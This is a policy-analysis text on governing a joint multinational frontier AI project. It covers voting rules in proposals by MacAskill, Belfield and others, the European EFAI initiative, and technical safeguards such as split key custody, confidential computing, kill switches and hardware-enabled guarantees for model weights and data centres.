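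These provisions for a missing arbitrator matter because without them a state can block arbitration by not naming one. The United Nations' headquarters agreement with the United States has no such provision for the American arbitrator. In 1987 Congress passed a law to close the Palestine Liberation Organization's mission to the UN in New York. The UN asked for arbitration and named its arbitrator, but the United States did not name one, so no tribunal was formed. In April 1988 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that the United States had to arbitrate, but it still did not. The mission stayed open because a federal judge in New York ruled that Congress had not clearly intended to override the headquarters agreement, and the government did not appeal.

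### What an award can repair

Neither Intelsat's arbitration clause nor EUMETSAT's has produced a published award. Intelsat's hearings were confidential, but every member would have received the tribunal's decision, so a completed case would probably have become known. Intelsat came closest in 2000, when its Board threatened to arbitrate over the ORBIT Act. The lack of known cases could mean that the clauses encouraged members to settle, or that members saw little point in winning an award against a partner they needed.

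An award is most useful when a state has lost money or legal status. Arbitrators can order a refund, declare a vote void or confirm that a state is still a member. But under article 9, neither EUMETSAT nor its members are liable to a member for losses from the interruption, delay or poor operation of EUMETSAT's services. A state that lost its weather data because the host had seized the control centre could argue that the article does not cover deliberate breaches, but it would have to win that argument before receiving compensation.

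The arbitrators also cannot enforce an award against a government that ignores it. The other members can expel that government, as they could at Intelsat, but expulsion is least effective against the largest member. EUMETSAT's dissolution clause applies whether a member leaves or is expelled, so expelling Germany for defying an award could end the organisation.

Arbitration is also slow compared with the ways a member can take control. Appointing an Intelsat tribunal could take a hundred days, and longer if the chairman had to act for an absent side. Only then could the tribunal "indicate" temporary measures to protect the parties' rights, and that word left some doubt about whether the parties had to obey. EUMETSAT's procedure allows four months for the appointments, and its convention does not mention temporary measures. A host state can close a control centre in an afternoon, and weather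 forecasts need data no more than a few hours old. No award could have erased Abdul Qadeer Khan's knowledge of Urenco's centrifuge designs, and the Eurodif settlement returned Iran's money but did not provide any uranium.

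## Votes and management in proposals for a joint frontier AI project

The founders of a consortium have to settle who votes, which decisions need more than a majority, and who does the technical work. Since 2024, several researchers have proposed answers for a jointly owned frontier AI project, mostly by adapting Intelsat, Airbus or a military programme. They disagree most about the role of the United States, which has the leading companies and most of the computing power. One proposal would give it a majority of the votes, another would let it decide everything after consulting its allies, and two would leave it out.

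### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher William MacAskill gives the most detailed proposal in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty in plain English. He wants a coalition of mainly democratic states to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. MacAskill is sure that many of his specifics are wrong and does not plan to take the research further, but his exact numbers make the plan easier to test than the other proposals.

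Nine states would found the organisation. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share secret intelligence as the Five Eyes. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, make things the chip industry cannot do without. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, which produces most of the world's advanced chips, to make it easier for China to join later as an ordinary member. Other countries and large companies could join by buying equity, which carries a share of the profits. He divides the equity as follows:

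- 52% for the United States;
- 15% for the other eight founders together;
- 10% for all countries "in good standing", half of it in equal shares and half by population;
- 23% for sale in stages to new members, including companies.

Only countries can vote, and their votes are proportional to their equity. A country also needs more than 1% of the investment for a seat on the board of governors. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15% in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would hold about 0.2% and the Netherlands about 0.9%. Neither would have a seat, even though the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

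In return, members would stop training frontier models on their own. Under the draft treaty, nobody in a member country could use more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train a model without the organisation's approval. Non-member countries that kept to the same limit would be in good standing, and could buy access to the organisation's models and trade in AI products. Members would refuse AI-related trade with all other countries.

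The organisation would pay one or more companies to develop the AI, and MacAskill suggests Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). In the draft treaty, major decisions include choosing the developer, setting limits on the values and behaviour it trains into the AI, deploying a model, releasing its weights, enforcing the rules and amending the treaty.

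### What 52% of the votes would be worth

MacAskill does not calculate how much voting power his rules would give each member. The figures that follow come from applying his rules to his percentages.

On ordinary decisions the United States would have 100% of the power on the Banzhaf index, because its 52% outweighs everyone else's 48%. On major decisions it would always have a veto, since 48% is far below two-thirds. Whether it would also need a partner depends on a point that MacAskill leaves open. Companies can buy some or all of the 23% for sale but cannot vote with it, and the two-thirds could be a share of all the equity or only of the equity that carries a vote. Suppose that companies buy the whole 23% and only voting equity counts:

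voting equity = 52 + 15 + 10 = 77;

American share of the votes = 52 ÷ 77 = 67.5%.

The United States would then have two-thirds of the votes by itself. The result also depends on whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes.

| Buyers of the 23% | Does the 10% carry votes? | American share of votes | Extra equity the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 52.0% | 14.7 points |
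| Countries | No | 57.8% | 8 points |
| Companies | Yes | 67.5% | None |
| Companies | No | 77.6% | None |

The 10% would probably carry no votes, because MacAskill lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership, and much of this equity would go to countries that are not members. If so, the last row also describes the organisation's first day, before it has sold any of the 23%. Countries would have to buy more than 11 of the 23 points before the United States needed anyone's help to reach two-thirds. If the 10% did carry votes, they would have to buy only a little over one point. The list of major decisions includes turning away a willing new member but not the timing or size of each sale, so the United States could slow sales to countries by its own vote.

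If all equity counts towards the total, the United States and the eight other founders would have 67% between them, only a third of a percentage point more than they need. Almost any founder could then block a major decision by voting no, unless a newer member made up the difference.

Wherever the United States can reach two-thirds alone, the founders' consent is the only remaining check. It would need five of the other eight founders, so any four could stop it, however little equity they held. There are 93 combinations of founders that include the United States and at least five others. The United States is critical to all 93, and each of the others is critical to 35, which gives

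American share of the power = 93 ÷ (93 + 8 × 35) = 24.9%.

| Kind of decision | United States | Each other founder |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 0% |
| Major, with six founders' consent | 24.9% | 9.4% |
| Major, under the draft treaty | 100% | 0% |

The last row differs from the second because the draft treaty omits the founders' consent and requires only two-thirds of the votes. This is probably an oversight, since MacAskill states the consent rule twice elsewhere. But a treaty binds its members by its text, so governments that signed this one would lose the strongest protection in the plan.

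The list of major decisions has gaps too. Intelsat's interim rules required support from other members for the budget, the charges to users and COMSAT's pay. None of these is on MacAskill's list, so the United States would decide them alone. It would also decide the size and date of each training run, within a safety policy that members would adopt by a two-thirds vote. The list also omits permission to train a large model outside the organisation, so the United States could grant it to an American company and refuse it to a Japanese one. If an American company broke the ban on unapproved training, the United States could veto enforcement.

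The draft treaty also has no procedure for deciding whether a question is major. If the board made that an ordinary decision, the United States could reclassify any question it expected to lose. Intelsat's members closed a similar loophole in 1971 by giving each Governor one vote on how a question should be classified.

### Why he accepts an American majority

MacAskill assumes that without a joint project, either the US government would build AGI alone or American companies would, and other countries would have no vote. A blocking minority on the most important decisions would therefore be a gain for the allies, and he expects the United States to accept it because it would still control ordinary business. A majority also lets the organisation act quickly. He considers a project led by the United Nations less feasible.

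MacAskill sees most of the benefit in two features. A monopoly would let the developer slow down at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking it, and the other members would make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. These aims conflict with the inducement he offers the United States, "a monopoly on the development of AGI which it largely controls". Its partners would agree from the start to give it power over ordinary decisions, which other consortia tried to keep from their strongest member. MacAskill relies on the rule for major decisions to limit that power, and on encrypted model weights, dispersed data centres and kill switches in case the United States breaks the rules.

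The smaller founders would also start with far fewer votes than their predecessors at Intelsat, 15% against 39%.

Like Intelsat's founders, MacAskill makes the first treaty temporary. Members would agree permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The draft has no rule for a missed deadline, so the American advantages would have no expiry date, as at Intelsat. Unlike at Intelsat, the second negotiation might also favour the United States, which could have more bargaining power after directing the development of AGI and would still have a veto over amendments. Its partners would be safer if the 52% lapsed on a fixed date, as COMSAT's management contract did.

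### Partners with a voice but no vote

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies in which the allies would have no formal votes. He considers unanimity, one vote per state and weighted voting like the International Monetary Fund's, but thinks each risks either deadlock or a decision against the United States. He thinks the US government would more likely decide after consulting the others. Allies that objected strongly enough could withdraw their money, researchers and chip-making equipment. Belfield argues that this threat would force the United States to keep most of them more or less satisfied.

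His closest model is the Joint Strike Fighter programme, which produced the F-35. Partner countries joined in three tiers, and those that paid more received more technology, better chances to bid for work and earlier deliveries. The programme also shows how little protection a paying partner has without a vote. In July 2019, after Turkey received Russian air-defence missiles, the United States removed it from the programme, although Turkey had contributed more than $1 billion and made hundreds of the aircraft's parts. The United States had a serious security argument, since the missile system's radar might have collected data on the F-35, but Turkey had no way to contest the decision within the programme.

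Belfield proposes starting with a pilot project and then deciding on each new generation of computing cluster, roughly every one to two years. Partners would have regular chances to stop paying, which would make their threats to leave more credible than those of Eurodif's members, who had already put their money into one enormous plant. But leaving would become less attractive as the project succeeded, because in a later phase chipmakers would sell their best products first, and perhaps only, to the partnership. A country that left then might be unable to buy chips for its own project. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would keep some leverage because they help make the chips, but Canada or Australia would have very little.

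In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a project with shareholders instead of member states. One or more companies would develop AGI, and governments would encourage people and institutions around the world to buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the work and promise not to expropriate the investors. Bostrom calls the model very imperfect but practical, especially if AGI is close, because the companies, stock markets and company law already exist.

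Foreign shareholders would receive part of the profits, and a large enough group of them might influence the choice of directors, but they could not vote on an American export ban or on a military order that took priority over other customers' orders. A foreign government that tried to buy a large stake would also face American screening of foreign investment. Like Intelsat's users after its privatisation in 2001, foreign investors would depend on American law staying favourable to them.

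### Plans for middle powers

Two groups of researchers have planned a project without the United States. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is written for what it calls bridge powers, countries with skilled researchers and some computing capacity but too little of either to stay at the frontier alone. It estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. It argues that a country risks losing access to American or Chinese models if it buys them, and falling behind if it avoids them.

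They expect the cost of a leading training run to rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of a leading computing cluster to rise from $3 billion to nearly $21 billion. Few bridge powers could keep paying for both, but a group might. By their count, 87 of the hundred most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who have moved to American companies, so the project might try to recruit all 87 but could not count on getting them.

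Abecassis and colleagues propose that member states oversee an appointed leadership with operational autonomy. They want decisions to be faster than in earlier multinational projects, and they leave the voting rule to the founders. That rule would settle whether governments could stop the leadership from starting a training run or releasing a model, which is the hardest question. Because no member would be as strong as the United States, the founders could choose something like EUMETSAT's double majority without making concessions to a dominant partner. The project would still depend on an outside supplier, as Spain did when it lost its aircraft sale to Venezuela, because advanced computing power in practice means American-made chips, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge.

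*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a commercial enterprise. Each country would choose a national entity, which could be a company such as France's Mistral or a public laboratory such as Japan's RIKEN. These entities would form a Public AI Company to train large models together, share computing power and sell access under one brand. Each entity would then adapt the models to its own language and run them in local data centres. The paper proposes starting with four laboratories instead of twenty and giving managers the freedom to put customers' needs before political concerns. It leaves the legal structure open, and the options include a merger, a cooperative and a looser federation.

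The comparison with Airbus is less reassuring than the title suggests. A company whose owners each contribute researchers, data or computing time would have the same problem with hidden costs as the original Airbus partnership, unless it could inspect the owners' accounts. The Airbus partners also needed one another to build every aircraft, whereas a trained AI model is easy to copy. Each national entity could keep running the version it had, much as each Urenco country has a plant at home, but the entity that led the training could refuse to share the next version.

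### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched a smaller project of this kind, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the French presidency's press release, describes a non-profit research laboratory that will start with more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl, have committed €800 million over five years. The participating countries plan to provide 100 million hours a year on the graphics processors (GPUs) of public computers for five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory should begin work in the second quarter of 2027.

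A year has 8,760 hours, so the computing time amounts to

100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 = about 11,400 GPUs running day and night.

Jupiter, a single German supercomputer, has 24,000 chips. The private money averages €160 million a year, well under half of what Abecassis and colleagues estimate for one leading training run in 2025. EFAI therefore cannot compete with the largest American companies on scale. Its founders want it to look beyond today's language models and do research that is too slow to pay off for venture capital and too expensive for universities.

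The governments have announced that they plan to set up a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), which EU law allows three or more member states to form. The Commission has promised to speed up the approval. An EDIC's statutes set its members' votes, so no division of votes is binding until the Commission approves the statutes. With equal votes and a simple majority, any four of the seven states could pass a decision. If votes depended on how much computing time each state contributed, the countries with the largest public supercomputers would gain the most.

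Under EU law, if companies join an EDIC as members, the states must together keep a majority of the votes, whatever the companies pay. The rule matters here because private partners are supplying most of the money. It might not cover the laboratory if the governments used the EDIC only to pool computing time and put the laboratory in a separate foundation with its own board. Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) names Piotr Sankowski, who heads the Polish research institute IDEAS, as a member of EFAI's advisory committee, but advisers do not normally have the power to decide.

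Private partners may also care less about votes than about the people and companies the laboratory produces. Tan and colleagues cite AMD's purchase of Silo, a Finnish AI company that had used publicly funded supercomputers, as an example of public money benefiting a foreign buyer. EFAI's founders hope it will lead to new companies, which AMD or any other investor could buy without having a vote in EFAI. But the founders also promise open science. If they publish the results, no member gains much by trying to deny them to the others, as with most of EUMETSAT's data.

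### Whether the United States would share control

Belfield compares an allied project with a purely American one and a private one on seven criteria. In his judgement, the allied project ranks first on five, including legitimacy and safety, but last on feasibility, the criterion that matters most here. The US government may not want to share its most powerful technology. It may also fear spies, and Belfield notes that Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union secrets from the American atomic bomb project, was a British citizen. He replies that the United States already shares highly sensitive intelligence with the same allies and could demand equally strict security.

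Intelsat is a partial precedent for American willingness to share control of a joint project. The United States did not need its partners' money, since COMSAT raised $200 million in its first sale of shares and could have sold more. Forethought points out in its study of Intelsat that the US government committed to a joint system before consulting any other government. A leading state may therefore share control for political reasons, such as Cold War prestige, even when it could pay for everything itself. But satellites needed ground stations abroad, which required foreign consent, whereas American AI companies can reach most foreign customers over the internet without a treaty.

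The study argues that the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites, mainly because of chips. MacAskill bases his list of threats on this dependence. The allies could withhold chips and chip-making machines, close their markets to American AI, build AGI themselves, or forbid their citizens to work on American projects. He also mentions cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. He admits that many of these steps look unlikely now, but thinks governments would act differently if they believed AGI was close.

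The threat over chips is weaker than it appears, because ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego and the United States could retaliate by withholding them. Taiwan's chip factories would give the allies more leverage, but MacAskill has left Taiwan out of the founding group. His project has a better chance if American leaders expect an explosive acceleration, but he thinks they are more likely to regard AI as comparable to electricity or the internet. His advice that the other democracies form a coalition before they approach Washington, as the Europeans did over Intelsat, makes sense either way.

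### Slow decisions and concentrated power

A consortium of governments might take too long to decide. EUMETSAT's members needed more than two years to adopt an extension of the Meteosat programme, longer than the interval Belfield gives between generations of computing clusters. MacAskill's remedy is the American majority, while Abecassis and colleagues and Tan and colleagues would give managers more freedom. Both remedies speed up decisions by taking power from most members. A third option is a voting threshold that falls after a period of deadlock, as Intelsat's did for some decisions. Opponents could then force a discussion without holding a permanent veto.

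Delay can also be useful, and MacAskill wants the organisation to be able to slow down. Under his voting rules, four founders could block a model's release indefinitely, but if the United States wanted a training run, the other eight founders together could not stop it unless the safety policy already forbade it. Their veto over release would come too late if a model were dangerous during training or while only the developer was using it.

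Concentration of power is a more serious concern than speed, because the project would have no competitors. MacAskill gives it as one of his main reasons for hesitating between a joint project and well-regulated private companies. In defending the joint project, he argues that each member of a coalition fears domination by the others and so insists on checks. Belfield adds that a leader would struggle to prepare a surprise attack if allies had to agree to it. Both arguments assume that the allies can see what the project is doing and can refuse to cooperate.

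The ban on training AI outside the project reduces weaker members' ability to refuse. In Daßler and colleagues' model, strong members hold back because weak ones can leave. A country that left MacAskill's organisation could still buy access to its AI models, as long as it did not try to build a rival. If it did, the members would cut it off from AI-related trade. A country that left would therefore still depend on the project.

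### A developer that knows more than its owners

MacAskill and Belfield both want private companies to do the technical work. The governors would have to ask the developer how capable a model was, whether it was safe to release and what a larger training run would achieve, and the developer would earn more from some answers than from others. COMSAT had a similar advantage at Intelsat and also cast the largest vote. MacAskill's developer would have no vote, which is an improvement, but the courts and officials of the strongest member, the United States, could still put pressure on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The first two are American, and Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company.

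In the F-35 programme, even the dominant government became dependent on its contractor. In 2023 Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force, criticised the original arrangements for not securing the technical data the government needed to maintain the aircraft independently of Lockheed Martin. MacAskill's draft treaty would prevent part of this problem by giving the organisation ownership of the models and other intellectual property. But Abecassis and colleagues note that AI developers protect their methods mainly as trade secrets, not patents. Much of that knowledge is in the heads of the developer's staff, so the governors would not gain access to it by owning the models.

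The governors could employ their own engineers, as EUMETSAT does, to write the requirements and check the developer's claims. They could also give the contract an end date and hire two developers, who could review each other's results. Two developers would cost more and give spies a second target. But with only one, the governors might find nobody else able to take over when the contract expired, because members would have banned frontier training everywhere else and the other companies would have fallen further behind each year.

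## Control of model weights and data centres in a joint project

A treaty can give the smaller founders votes, but a government that controls the data centres might ignore those votes. MacAskill worries that the United States could take over the data centres once the project had built AGI, and he proposes three safeguards. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The project would encrypt the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that decrypting them required the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres.

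The draft treaty that Forethought published with the plan contains only the first of these. It places half the computing power on American territory and half on the territory of "a Founding Member country or countries". The United States is a founding member, so on a literal reading it could host both halves. Encryption and kill switches appear only in MacAskill's outline, which calls for encryption only if it is technically feasible.

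### Six pieces out of nine

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a version of the plan with footnotes, suggests Shamir's method of secret sharing. The simplest way to apply it would be to encrypt the whole file with one short key and split the key, since the weights of a large model can fill terabytes. Two-thirds of nine founders is six, so

founders needed to block decryption = 9 − 6 + 1 = 4.

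Of the 130 possible groups of six or more founders, 93 include the United States and the other 37 could decrypt the model without it. Any four founders could block decryption, however little they had invested.

These numbers do not match the voting rules, which give the United States a veto over every major decision, including when to deploy a model or release its weights. If the United States vetoed a release, six of the other eight founders would still have enough pieces of the key to open the file. Doing so would break the treaty, but the United States could not prevent it by withholding its own piece.

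American negotiators would probably notice this and ask for more pieces. The smallest allocation that reproduces the voting rule gives the United States four pieces and every other founder one, with a threshold of nine:

United States + five others = 4 + 5 = 9, which is enough;

United States + four others = 4 + 4 = 8, which is not enough;

all eight others without the United States = 8, which is not enough.

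Each member's share of the key would then match its share of the votes, but the United States could deny the model to everyone else by withholding its pieces. Giving every member an equal number of pieces would protect the allies better, but it would be harder to persuade Washington to accept.

### From training to the next version

Split custody, in which a threshold of members must agree to unlock the weights, protects them only while nobody is using them, and an AI project uses its weights almost all the time. During training, the weights change every few seconds, and the chips need them unencrypted for each calculation. Six governments cannot approve every step, so split custody gives no protection during training. Engineers also save copies during the run so that a breakdown does not destroy months of work. They can encrypt those copies, but only on machines that have just held the unencrypted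 weights.

Once training ends and the encrypted weights are in storage, split custody of the key works as intended if nobody has seen the whole key or kept an unencrypted copy of the weights. The founders can prevent any single party from holding the whole key by generating it jointly. Ruling out an unencrypted copy is harder, because no cryptographic test can show that a copy does not exist.

To load the model onto chips, six founders supply their pieces of the key, and a machine combines them to open the file that holds the model's weights. On an ordinary server, whoever runs that machine could copy the key and open the file again without asking the founders. The internet's root key avoids this problem because it stays inside a device that is kept in a safe and taken out for only a few hours each quarter. A large AI model can't be locked away like this because it has to run on thousands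 of chips at once.

While the model serves users, its weights stay in the chips' memory, perhaps for months. A founder that changes its mind can withhold its piece of the key the next time the weights are loaded, but it cannot take back weights already in memory. Because machines fail and restart, either six governments have to answer requests for the key at any hour, probably through automatic systems, or the operator has to keep the key. ICANN faced a similar choice during the pandemic and let its staff work without the outside officers.

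Developers often make a new version of a model by training the old one further. This produces a new file, which is unprotected until someone encrypts it, even if the old file was encrypted. If the developer skips that step, the project's best model may be unprotected. Split custody therefore protects the weights in storage and gives the founders a say over when to load them. At every other stage, protection depends on the hardware, the staff and whoever controls the building.

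### Hiding the weights from the operator

Confidential computing is the main technique for protecting weights while they are in use. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's version, in which the processor encrypts a program's memory with keys that the machine's operator never has and detects attempts to alter that memory.

A founder in another country also needs to know which program is running. Remote attestation provides that information in three steps:

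1. The processor computes a short fingerprint of the software at launch.
2. It signs a report containing the fingerprint, using a key that derives from fuses set in the factory.
3. The founder checks the signature against the chipmaker's certificates and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it approved.

Each founder could release its piece of the key only after this check, and the pieces would be combined inside the protected chip. This would largely solve the problem at the loading stage. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) explains that the technique separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data.

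Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work with confidential computing on and off on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Turning it on slowed well-configured serving by only about 1–3% and training by 10–13%, mostly because the chips had to encrypt their traffic with one another. Poor configurations caused slowdowns of 30–40%. The researchers did not measure traffic between servers, which a project spread over several countries would need in large amounts.

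A matching fingerprint proves only that the approved software is running. The software may still be unsafe or contain a back door. If the developer keeps its code secret, the founders cannot calculate the fingerprint themselves. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes running automated checks on the secret code inside a protected chip, which would sign the results without revealing the code. The prototype ran a standard security scanner on Python code, which is much easier than checking a frontier model. Imamura also warns that a developer could run many audits and present only the favourable ones, so the founders would have to specify the tests in advance.

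Confidential computing also cannot stop the host from shutting down the service because, as Asad and colleagues point out, no chip can guarantee a service when someone can turn the machine off.

The technique is weakest against someone with physical access. In 2025, researchers showed that a person who could reach a running machine could extract secrets from it with cheap equipment. According to Schneier on Security, one of these attacks defeated the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. Intel responded that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection (*TEE.fail*, 2025). *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that a full repair requires hardware changes, and that machines in closely guarded data centres are harder to attack. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) attributes the weakness to chipmakers' commercial choice to accept less physical resistance in return for very low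 running costs. Buyers therefore have to judge the building's security separately from the attestation.

An ordinary cloud customer can reasonably rely on the cloud company's guards, because the company has little to gain by attacking its own machines. In a consortium, the member that the others fear may be the one employing the guards. Imamura recommends that a neutral third party host the machine if one side has a reason to cheat, but none of the nine founders would be neutral about AGI. The founders could station staff in one another's data centres and add seals and cameras. This would help them notice an intrusion, but foreign inspectors could not stop the host's police from seizing a building.

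A further problem in the American half is that the operator and the chipmaker both answer to the US government. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that the two would have to collude to defeat this kind of protection, which is reassuring only if they are independent.

### Who can stop the data centres

MacAskill would give the leaders of every founding country access to the kill switches, which seems to mean that any one of them could act alone. This would strongly deter a takeover by the United States, which would have to win over or disable all eight partners. But each founder could also threaten to stop the project in an unrelated dispute over trade or defence. New Zealand, which might invest too little for a seat on the board, would have as much power to shut it down as the United States. Because capture includes denying the service to others, this kind of switch would make a takeover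 by one member harder but would also give each of the nine founders a means of capture.

Requiring several members to act together reduces that danger. Suppose that each founder has a 2% chance in any year of using the switch wrongly, and that their mistakes are independent. With a switch that any one of them can use,

chance of a wrongful shutdown in a year = 1 − 0.98⁹ = 16.6%.

If four must act together, the chance falls to about one in 50,000. It is too optimistic to assume that governments act independently, since a false alarm or a shared dispute could lead several to act at once, but the difference would still be large.

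Four founders can also block decryption under the six-of-nine rule. If four could stop the machines as well, the project would need the consent of at least six founders to keep running, whereas a decryption key alone requires their consent only when the operator loads the model. The United States could then keep the machines running during an attempted shutdown only if at least five other founders refused to join the attempt.

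The founders could also make a short pause easier to order than permanent destruction. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a project under the US government alone and recommends emergency pauses that either technical staff or leaders could trigger. In a joint project, the rules might allow any one founder to pause work for a few days but require four founders to approve a longer stop or the destruction of chips. Galileo's emergency orders work in a similar way. A founder could still abuse short pauses by repeating them, so the rules would need to limit their number.

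A remote off switch has to work inside a building that the host controls. If the chips stop when they receive a signal, the host can cut the cable before the signal arrives. A safer design lets the chips run only while they keep receiving fresh, signed permission, so cutting the cable also stops them. To keep them running, the host would have to tamper with the chips, which might take longer and would be easier for inspectors to notice. But even a successful shutdown would not recover weights that the host had already copied to another site.

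Forethought concedes in its footnotes that the United States might not accept the original kill switches. It suggests a milder version, in which each founder owns a fixed share of the chips and can destroy only its own. If each country's chips were on its own territory, the allies could destroy their half, but the American half would keep running. The milder version would therefore do little to stop the United States, even though the United States is more likely to accept it.

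### Chips with rules that several states control

A more ambitious proposal would build the founders' rules into the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This processor could encrypt weights before they left the device, so that only other approved devices could read them. Opening the enclosure would erase its secrets and could permanently disable the chip. If it worked, the design would extend protection to training, serving and copying, where split custody fails.

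The second processor could also enforce rules, such as a requirement that several governments approve any large training run. MacAskill's plan lacks this requirement and would let the United States order a run by an ordinary vote. Petrie and colleagues also describe an arrangement in which one state runs another's model on protected chips that the first state owns. The developer could not withdraw the model or see how that state used it, and the state could not copy or alter the model. A small founder would keep its access whatever the United States decided, which neither a kill switch nor a share of the key can guarantee.

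Someone has to be able to change the rules as AI develops. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a basic design in which all of a small group of major states must sign each new set of rules. Each set expires after a fixed period, such as three months, and a chip without valid rules stops working. This forces every user to update, but it would also let one state shut down all the chips by refusing to sign. The paper therefore lets a smaller number of signatories, such as a majority, extend the existing rules. EUMETSAT has a similar rule for years in which its members cannot agree on a budget.

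Choosing how many states must sign an extension is difficult. If one signature is enough, a state can agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If the group has three members and an extension takes two signatures, any two can threaten to shut down the third's data centres. Aarne and Petrie also consider letting k of n states change the rules, but expect major powers to demand a veto because a majority could write rules that harm one country's chips. The United States would probably also demand a veto under a six-of-nine rule.

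The founders would also have to trust the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of finished devices. If a manufacturer had doctored 1,000 devices and inspectors tested one in every thousand, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%.

Inspecting a small sample of chips could deter a state that needed thousands of altered chips for secret training. But stealing a model might take only one altered device, which the same inspection would have a 0.1% chance of finding. Another option is to put two processors in each device, one from each of two rival blocs, and lock the device if their outputs differ. Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors.

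This technology is still at the research stage. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect it to take several years to develop strong enough physical security and checking methods. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe the engineering work still needed on the enclosure, the processor and the automated checks. Software alone is not yet a practical substitute. The think tank IFP describes purely cryptographic methods of checking AI work as "egregiously expensive". Early hardware might depend on locks, seals and cameras, so a project that began in the next year or two would still rely heavily on the host's good faith.

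### Training across several countries

Dividing the data centres among countries would be pointless if the project could not use them together. *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026) describes two main ways to share a training run. Under data parallelism, each site holds a complete copy of the model, trains it on different data and regularly combines its changes with those from the other sites. Under pipeline parallelism, each site holds only some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next site. Slow long-distance links can delay training under either method.

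If each site held a full copy of the model, any host could seize a working version. Dividing the model's layers among the sites would mean that no host had the whole model, and the sites would depend on one another as the Airbus factories do. However, any one host could then stop the training run by disconnecting its site. The project would also have to keep the layers apart whenever it saved or served the model, or a single data centre would end up with all of them.

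Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates how much time and money the full-copy method would add to a very large training run. In its scenario, 23 sites in the eastern United States train a model with 72 trillion weights. The sites together draw 10 gigawatts and are linked by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. Each round of computing takes about five seconds, and combining the results takes less than a quarter of a second. Even if the chips waited each time, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. The network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres.

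Oceans make this harder, mainly because of the amount of data. Signals travel through fibre at about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so a ring of 40,000 kilometres, the circumference of the Earth, would add

40,000 × 5 microseconds = 0.2 seconds

to each round. With links as fast as those Epoch AI assumes, the total delay would be about 8%. But each link has to carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a cable across the Atlantic. With a single cable of that size, exchanging the data would take almost six seconds per round and more than double the length of the run. Microsoft's network for linking AI data centres carries up to 400 terabits per second, according to *Multicluster training*, or one-fifteenth of what Epoch AI's design needs.

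Newer methods reduce the traffic by combining results less often. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from a Google team, describes a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps while a central synchroniser merges the changes in the background. The synchroniser needs results from only a minimum number of sites, so the others can continue if one drops out. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, the chips did useful work 40% of the time as a single group and 86% of the time when split into sixteen groups.

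*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a model with 12 billion weights, trained this way across four American regions over links of only 2–5 gigabits per second, matched the quality of one trained in a single place. That model was 6,000 times smaller than the one in Epoch AI's example, so the test does not settle whether the method works at the frontier. However, a theoretical analysis in *Agora* (2026), a project for training over the internet, suggests that communication limits ease as models grow.

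Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model improves through trial and error, is easier to spread across data centres. *AuroraRL* (2026) found that sending all 8 billion weights of a model took 17 seconds on a fast link and more than nine minutes on a slow one. Sending only the weights that had changed made the speed of the link matter much less.

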